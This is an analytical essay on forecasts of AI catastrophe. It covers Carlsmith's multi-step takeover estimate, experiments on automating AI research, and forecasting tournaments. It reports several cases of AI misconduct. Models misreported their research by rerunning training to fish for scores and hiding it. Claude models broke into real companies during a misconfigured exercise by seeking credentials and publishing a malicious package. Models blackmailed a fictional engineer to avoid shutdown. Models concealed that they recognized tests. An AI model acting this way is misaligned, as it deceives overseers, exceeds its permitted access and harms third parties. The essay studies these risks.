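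Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI will probably lead to catastrophe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organizations change how they work. The last two stages usually take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so institutions have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will cause accidents and help criminals, and want governments to prepare by making society more resilient.

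The accounts of takeover, gradual loss and misuse could all be true at once. The view of AI as a normal technology conflicts most directly with fast takeover because, on that view, events will move slowly enough for people to correct mistakes.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

To estimate the chance of a takeover by 2070, Carlsmith split the scenario into six steps and gave each a probability, given that all the earlier steps had happened.

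| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
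| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. When he used low and high estimates for the same steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, which better reflects how uncertain he was. He first released the report in 2021, and in 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising only the third step from 40% to 80% would bring the product to about 10%.

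This method risks what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Dividing an event into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability can make it look unlikely, especially if the steps depend on one another. Suppose a catastrophe has three steps, and AI systems are equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If they are easy to control, each step has a 10% chance of happening, and if they are hard, each has a 90% chance. Each step's average probability is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The correct probability of the catastrophe is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, which is 36.5%.

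Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, because his probabilities are conditional. In the example, anyone who learns that the first step has happened should suspect that AI is hard to control and raise the probability of the second step to 82%. If the second step has happened too, the probability of the third rises to 89%. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 then gives the correct 36.5%. But the method requires people to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened and revise their estimates for the later ones, and they may well revise too little.

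As a check, Carlsmith recast the argument in three steps instead of six and again got about 5%. He admitted that the check was weak, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. A better check would be for people who had never seen the six steps to estimate the three.

The multiplication also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith left out, for example, catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power and ones in which misaligned systems do harm without seeking power. His figure is not an estimate of the total risk from AI, although readers often treat it as one. Even if every number in his table were right, an independent 3% chance of catastrophe from misuse would raise the total to nearly 8%.

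### How fast AI can automate AI research

If AI systems could do the research that makes AI better, progress might speed up until people had little time to notice and fix mistakes. Fast takeover scenarios often depend on this step. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would happen, because research needs more than coding.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test by the research group Epoch AI, which asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, to invent a new way of training language models. Each had to think of ideas, write the code, run the tests and decide what to try next, with 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper by humans, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

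Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement over an existing baseline, but it also slowed training. At equal training times it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have done this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also wrote misleading reports. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score to report. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A human would have to check everything, which makes automated research slower and more expensive.

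Owen and Bye compared the models with only one human paper. That was a demanding standard, because the paper was a published success and most researchers' ideas for new training methods also fail. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, describes two case studies, each of which gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper to work on. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

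The trend in AI capabilities gives less support to the expectation of slow change. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts this length at 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026, a more than thousandfold increase in about four years. In November 2026, METR reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

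Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly count the Epoch result as support, since the models could do the engineering but not the part that needs judgement. Someone who expects a takeover can answer that the 15% figure describes autumn 2026, and that the trend matters more. Carlsmith's first step allows until 2070, so one failed test barely changes its probability. The misleading reports also fit his third step, because both models looked more useful than they were. The result hardly matters to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance. It matters a little more for misuse, because faster research would give attackers new abilities before defenders had adapted.

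### Misbehaviour outside the laboratory

For years, most evidence of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes came from invented situations, so critics could say the models were acting out a story. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed cases with real victims. OpenAI announced on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained access to three organizations' systems.

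Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September that added a fourth incident. In all four incidents, a model was playing capture the flag, a security exercise in which the player breaks into a target computer to find a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the exercise and left the model online. The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

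The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Its plan was to publish a malicious program on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and wait for its target to install it. Registering required an email address, and to get one, the model tried to obtain a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number and tried to use other people's credentials for online payment services. It eventually found a free email provider and published the program. Fifteen outside machines installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One machine leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

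In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet around them as simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly made that judgment about only 1% during the run.

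The researchers also restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack, and edited what it saw. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only a blunt statement that the machine was on the live internet stopped it from using that route. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model in 90% of runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

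Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The experiments are good evidence for both. Researchers can return an AI system to the moment before a decision, change one fact and run it again hundreds of times, which they cannot do with a volcano or a war. The results show that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain what it did, but they do not establish that it secretly knew otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence of deliberate dishonesty.

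The rate of such incidents is unknown because it depends on how often models have an impossible task, an open internet connection and instructions to hack something, which nobody has measured. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but few of the models in those transcripts worked under all three conditions, so dividing seven by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate.

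The incidents show part of Carlsmith's fourth step on a tiny scale. Mythos 5 looked for money and credentials as a means to an end, as his argument predicts, but that end was the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide anything, and the damage was nowhere near $1 trillion. Yudkowsky and Soares have more reason to cite Anthropic's search of its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning, which failed to identify a single cause.

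Someone who sees AI as a normal technology can read the same incidents as industrial accidents. A contractor made a mistake, and Anthropic thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four. This reading explains the cause reasonably well but the response less well, because nobody noticed the earliest incident, from January, until August. The incidents also support the misuse account by providing evidence of ability. A model without its usual cyber safeguards broke into real companies, and a criminal could have ordered the break-ins without relying on the model to misunderstand its instructions. The incidents provide little evidence about the gradual loss of human influence, which could happen even with systems that always obey.

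### Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will encounter. Carlsmith's third step becomes less likely if training in good conduct carries over to unfamiliar situations. If the training works only in situations like those it covered, a model could pass every test and still behave badly in an unfamiliar one.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) followed up at Anthropic on tests in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* used three kinds of staged scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

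The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenes in which an AI resisted temptation, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the AI in the scenes also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. However, this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits that the researchers had kept separate, so it had made the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

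Training worked better with examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI itself faced no temptation and took no actions. These examples produced about the same improvement on the staged temptations with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after a model was trained on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave). In a related test, the benefits of such documents persisted through later training by trial and error.

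These experiments are strong evidence that some good conduct can carry over, because the advice and the temptations had so little in common. They are weaker evidence of how far it carries over, because Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of faults. The researchers also report that Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the staged temptations. Claude Opus 4.7 had therefore presumably been trained this way when it attacked a company it had correctly recognized as real.

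Anthropic's September assessment reports that, while developing Mythos 5, the company tried some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. Researchers later gave a half-trained copy of the model a wider range of such exercises. Its median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from 6 to 2, compared with 4 for the released model. The training therefore helped in situations it had not covered, though the experiment used only 12 scenarios.

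Seven months after Kutasov's study, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method generalized poorly, and had to try many datasets to find one that did well. Lindsey's remark is a judgement from experience rather than a measurement, but he has no obvious reason to disparage his employer's methods.

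Because of the advice experiment, Carlsmith's readers should probably lower the probability they give his third step a little, and then ask whether the method will still work on much more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will not. They expect the failure to come once a system is powerful enough to win, so no test on present models, however good, can refute them. Evan Hubinger, who took part in Kutasov's study, has a less extreme version of the worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

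An AI system's good behavior would help less against the other dangers. A system that behaved as trained in every new situation would refuse to help a terrorist, but someone with a copy of the model could retrain it. A well-behaved system could also take people's jobs, and with them their influence, more smoothly than a badly behaved one. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer not to depend on good behavior and want safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what it can do without a person's approval.

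### Why AI systems are hard to test

Tests of AI systems go out of date within months because the systems change, whereas an ice cliff measured this year will behave much the same next year. While Owen and Bye were finishing their work, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. The newer models still fell short of the paper's results, but the test could no longer show whether they could have invented the method. Epoch AI will have to find a new paper each time this happens. METR's researchers likewise report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

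Unlike a physical system, an AI system may also recognize a test and behave differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists among the preconditions for power-seeking that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Some models now appear to have this awareness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates the numbers inside a model into ordinary sentences. They trained one model to describe the numbers and a second to reconstruct them from the description alone, so the description had to carry real information. When the tool was used in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so.

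Test recognition can bias a result in either direction. Suppose a model recognizes 75% of tests. If it never misbehaves in those tests but misbehaves in 4% of the situations it classifies as real, the measured rate will be 1%, a quarter of the true rate. Now suppose it treats simulations as harmless games and misbehaves in 40% of the tests it recognizes, but in only 2% of the situations it classifies as real. The measured rate will be about 30%. The true rate will be 2% if the model never mistakes reality for a simulation, and nearly 6% if it makes that mistake 10% of the time.

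Anthropic ran into the second problem when it tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke misbehaviour. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage, but it could still mislead if some models are better at spotting a simulation.

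More realistic simulations would reduce the problem, but they might also teach models that even convincing situations are fake. Anthropic suspects something like this already happens, because so much of a model's training happens in simulations. Researchers could instead study behaviour in real use, but serious cases are rare there and nobody can choose the conditions.

The written reasoning that researchers rely on is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. Anthropic's investigators mistakenly took written reasoning at face value in July, and they relied heavily on it in their September assessment.

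Most of this evidence comes from the companies that make the systems. Anthropic chose which transcripts to search, designed the experiments and graded many of the results with its own models. It has a commercial interest in appearing safe, though it also published embarrassing findings, including the training decision it regrets. Outsiders can run a finished model, as Epoch AI did, but they usually cannot see its training data, examine unreleased versions or search the company's records for unreported incidents.

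Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse, going further than Los Alamos did with its simulated fire. It has also signed an agreement that lets METR investigate all four incidents, see transcripts from outside the incident periods, and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent.

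## Attempts to reconcile forecasts of AI catastrophe

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organization that studies prediction, brought together 22 informed people to find out why they disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their estimates ranged from one in a billion to 65%. They argued for two months, and participants in a larger tournament the institute had run the year before argued for five. Most participants barely changed their estimates.

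### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, according to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records of predicting world events, mostly less than two years ahead.

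The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. Next they joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally they read another team's arguments before giving their last forecasts. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

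| Median estimate, by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The first two rows, from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, cover specialists in all the fields, while the last two cover only the AI specialists. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the groups disagreed most about AI and that their views hardly converged, although they had exchanged millions of words. Karger calls it puzzling that rational people rewarded for persuading each other did not end up closer.

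Some commentators thought the disagreement had a simple explanation. AI had been one topic among many, the superforecasters might never have absorbed the arguments, and some of the "AI experts" might have known little about AI risk. The institute designed its next project partly to test these suspicions.

### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. They all argued on a private forum for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and each had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. A shorter version of the paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk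 debates* (2025).

The project tested four possible reasons for the disagreement. The two groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

The disagreement persisted despite considerable effort. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics also read a long series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the ones the other side had written for itself. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out an important omission. The concerned group's first argument was that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive, and the sceptics'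 version of the list left it out.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so current events lowered the group's estimates at least as much as the debate did.

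The study defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a tiny economy, for at least a million years. This excludes a world in which AI systems rule over billions of people. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% includes such a world, so it is not directly comparable with the figures here. But the narrow definition explains little of the gap, since the medians were still 32% and 1% when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

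### How much a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of a larger dispute. The answer to an ideal crux would bring opponents into agreement. Suppose Alice puts the risk from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know in 2030 whether the growth happened, their estimates of the risk will be almost the same.

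The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate questions. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" by 2030 (2070 for one question about growth) and what their risk estimate would be if it was.

The best near-term crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that leading models can spread copies of themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael were the middle pair when the researchers ranked all 121 possible pairs of opponents by how much this question would reduce their disagreement. Their estimates of the risk were:

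| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The expected gap after 2030 is

P(yes) × gap if yes + P(no) × gap if no

Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers converted these to odds, 0.176 and 0.460, and took the geometric mean, 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. On average, waiting for the answer would reduce the 22.7-point disagreement by about 1 point, or 4.6%.

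Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. For two estimates a and b, their measure works out as

disagreement = (b − a) × [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))]

The logarithmic gap between Blake and Yael is now 1.135. It would rise to 1.603 after a "yes" and fall to 0.923 after a "no", giving an expected value of 1.074, which is 5.3% lower than now. The researchers also describe this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but they seem to have applied the percentage fall in the logarithmic gap to the ordinary gap. Either way, the best question they found would be expected to settle about a twentieth of the dispute.

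A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael. The gap is still expected to shrink, because both think "no" is more likely and a "no" would make Yael less worried. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. People with very low estimates cannot expect large changes of mind without contradicting themselves. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to evidence that would raise the estimate to 1%, because otherwise the estimate should already be higher.

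The researchers also measured how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question, as a share of what they would learn from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. For example, someone might put the risk at 20% and think a question has a 35% chance of being answered "yes". If a "yes" would raise their estimate to 28% and a "no" would lower it to 15.7%, the question supplies only about 2% of the possible information. Even for the question each participant expected to learn most from, the median share was about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

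For each group, the most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics would learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters. Participants probably meant that their peers would have a good reason for changing their minds, not that they would simply copy them. Even so, the answers suggest that each group might accept new evidence only after people it already trusts have done so.

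The question about METR runs until the end of 2030 and resolves "yes" only if testers conclude that models have all three abilities. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Mythos 5's search for money and credentials resembled one of them.

### Where the two groups agreed

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and they thought societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

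The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The columns do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the bottom row, in which even sceptics see a real chance of disaster. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the row combines extinction with a miserable but living population, and nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 2900. The table is better evidence that the groups disagree about timing. Sceptics who expect most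 of the danger after 2100 have reason to think that people will have time to deal with it.

### Different starting points

The remaining disagreement seemed to come from different views about how to forecast in general. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of specific events rarely happen, and they were wary of theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to a technology this new.

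One concerned participant described two habits of reasoning, "default-success" and "default-failure". Someone with the first habit lists the steps that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplies their probabilities, and gets a low chance of extinction. Someone with the second lists the steps that must go right for humanity to survive and gets a low chance of survival. Both calculations are valid if each step's probability takes the earlier steps into account, and done properly they should give the same answer. If they differ, at least one person has left out a route or misjudged how the steps depend on each other.

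Readers of the institute's summary discussed why the concerned group relied so heavily on theory. One suggested that people who predict an unprecedented event have no precedents to cite. Another agreed that this was probably the reason, but replied that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. The reply is fair, since knowing why the arguments are long does not make them more reliable. But the superforecasters earned their records on questions where precedent is usually a good guide, so their resistance is less informative here than it would be for an election.

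The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose for their disagreement, so its medians do not represent AI researchers or forecasters in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. Nobody gave forecasts for several cruxes coming true together, though such a combination might have changed minds much more than any single crux.

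The conditional estimates were also unstable. One question was whether AI would cause two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that a "yes" would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants had mostly predicted that new policies would hardly affect their views, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of growing political attention.

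Better ways to check conditional forecasts may be coming. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that the institute is building a test of how well they handle conditional ones. When the institute tried this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

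### How the forecasts have scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Across four measures of this progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and specialists gave them 24.6%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median specialist had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

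Across all the resolved questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology. The specialists had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Individuals in both groups were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public, but they were not more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

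Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a more recent set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. That summer, according to Alexander, superforecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem in 2026 at 5%.

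Todd includes his own mistakes. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He made that forecast for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), another of the institute's projects, in which experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The short time is some excuse for the misses, since Todd calls his own entries rushed, but the errors were all in the same direction, which suggests that haste was not the only cause.

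Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, and some have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath test at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were fairly close on two other tests and 20 points too low on Cybench. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%.

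Economic forecasts were more accurate than technical ones. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and there have been none. This fits the view of AI as a normal technology, which predicts that abilities will improve well before the economy changes. However, AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected.

### Whether accuracy on progress makes a risk estimate more credible

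Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions will have answers by 2030, and one side may turn out to have understood AI better. The institute asks how much, if at all, people should then trust that side's estimate for 2100. The same question already applies to the results so far.

In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Matthews argues for more trust in people who took rapid AI progress seriously, because several of them made specific predictions that came closer to the truth than the consensus. Others had dismissed them using rules of thumb that failed, such as that futurism is unrigorous or that mainstream institutions would react if the matter were important. Some sceptics use similar rules to argue that the risk is low. Their argument that AI will not become dangerous before 2100 also depends on how quickly AI improves, so their record of predicting AI progress is directly relevant.

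Suppose someone gives equal weight to the tournament's AI specialists, who put extinction from AI at 3%, and its superforecasters, who put it at 0.38%. The combined estimate is about 1.7%. The specialists gave about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters to the actual results on AI progress. If the four results count as one test, the specialists' weight rises from 50% to 72%, and the combined estimate rises to 2.3%. If they count as four independent tests, the ratio is about 65, the specialists get over 98% of the weight, and the estimate is 3.0%. Treating the results as one test is more accurate, because the same fast-moving technology produced all four.

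The case against more trust is that the calculation assumes skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting extinction. The tournament data don't support this assumption, since the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This evidence is not decisive either, because only 38 questions had answers, most had nothing to do with AI, and a good record on AI might matter more than a good record on unrelated topics such as hydrogen prices.

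Participants in the 2023 project gave stronger evidence in their answers about AI progress. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10%. Neither group expected the outcome to change its estimate of catastrophe much. The concerned group's median estimate would be 20% if AI solved such problems, slightly lower than if it did not. Ten participants said economic growth above 15% in a single year would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of danger.

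A good record of forecasting AI progress should raise trust in a person's view of when powerful systems will arrive. It is weak evidence about whether those systems will have dangerous aims or whether societies will respond in time. Sceptics who expected slow progress should shift some of their estimated risk from later centuries into this one. How much they should shift depends on how far their scepticism relied on slow progress, since some had other reasons for it, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

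### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can work out a probability from many similar past events, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's orbit. Neither exists for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on that judgement makes it look more scientific than it is.

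They also doubt that a forecaster's record can help with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 90% if the first forecaster is right and 37% if the second is. If none happened, the result would favour the first forecaster by only about two and a half to one, although their estimates differ tenfold, and human extinction does not allow even one repeatable test.

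Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that governments cannot avoid judging the risk, because ignoring a danger amounts to treating its probability as negligible. Huw Price made much the same point about doing nothing. Defenders also argue that a stated number is easier to challenge than a hidden assumption.

The right policy may not depend on which side is correct. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Even the median sceptic's 0.12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 implies almost 10 million expected deaths, given a population of 8 billion. That is about 125,000 a year, more than a thousand times the National Research Council's 2010 estimate of annual deaths from asteroids.

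This reply works only if the low estimates are reliable to within a factor of about a thousand, and they may not be. The sceptics' first estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3%. At one in a billion, the expected number of deaths this century is eight. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not put 20% or 0.12% into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measurement. Their objection applies less to using such numbers to find out what people disagree about. Without the numbers, the researchers could not have learned that sceptics and concerned participants expected powerful AI equally often, or that the answers to most of the near-term questions people argue about would hardly change their minds.

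### Panels on AI

Two international panels now assess the evidence without settling on a single probability. One, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is among the researchers most worried about AI. Independent specialists write the report, and an advisory panel nominated by about 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations comments on drafts. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, but they do not approve this report that way. The second edition, which had more than 100 contributors, came out in February 2026.

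The International AI Safety Report describes expert disagreement in words rather than numbers. Its first edition, published in January 2025, stated that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. This summary is accurate and avoids false precision, but readers cannot tell how many experts hold each view or what evidence would change their minds. The report could add a short list of the questions that most divide experts, with each camp's forecasts, without requiring agreement on the overall risk.

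The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, with limits on how many could share a nationality or employer. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but makes no policy recommendations, beginning with one for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

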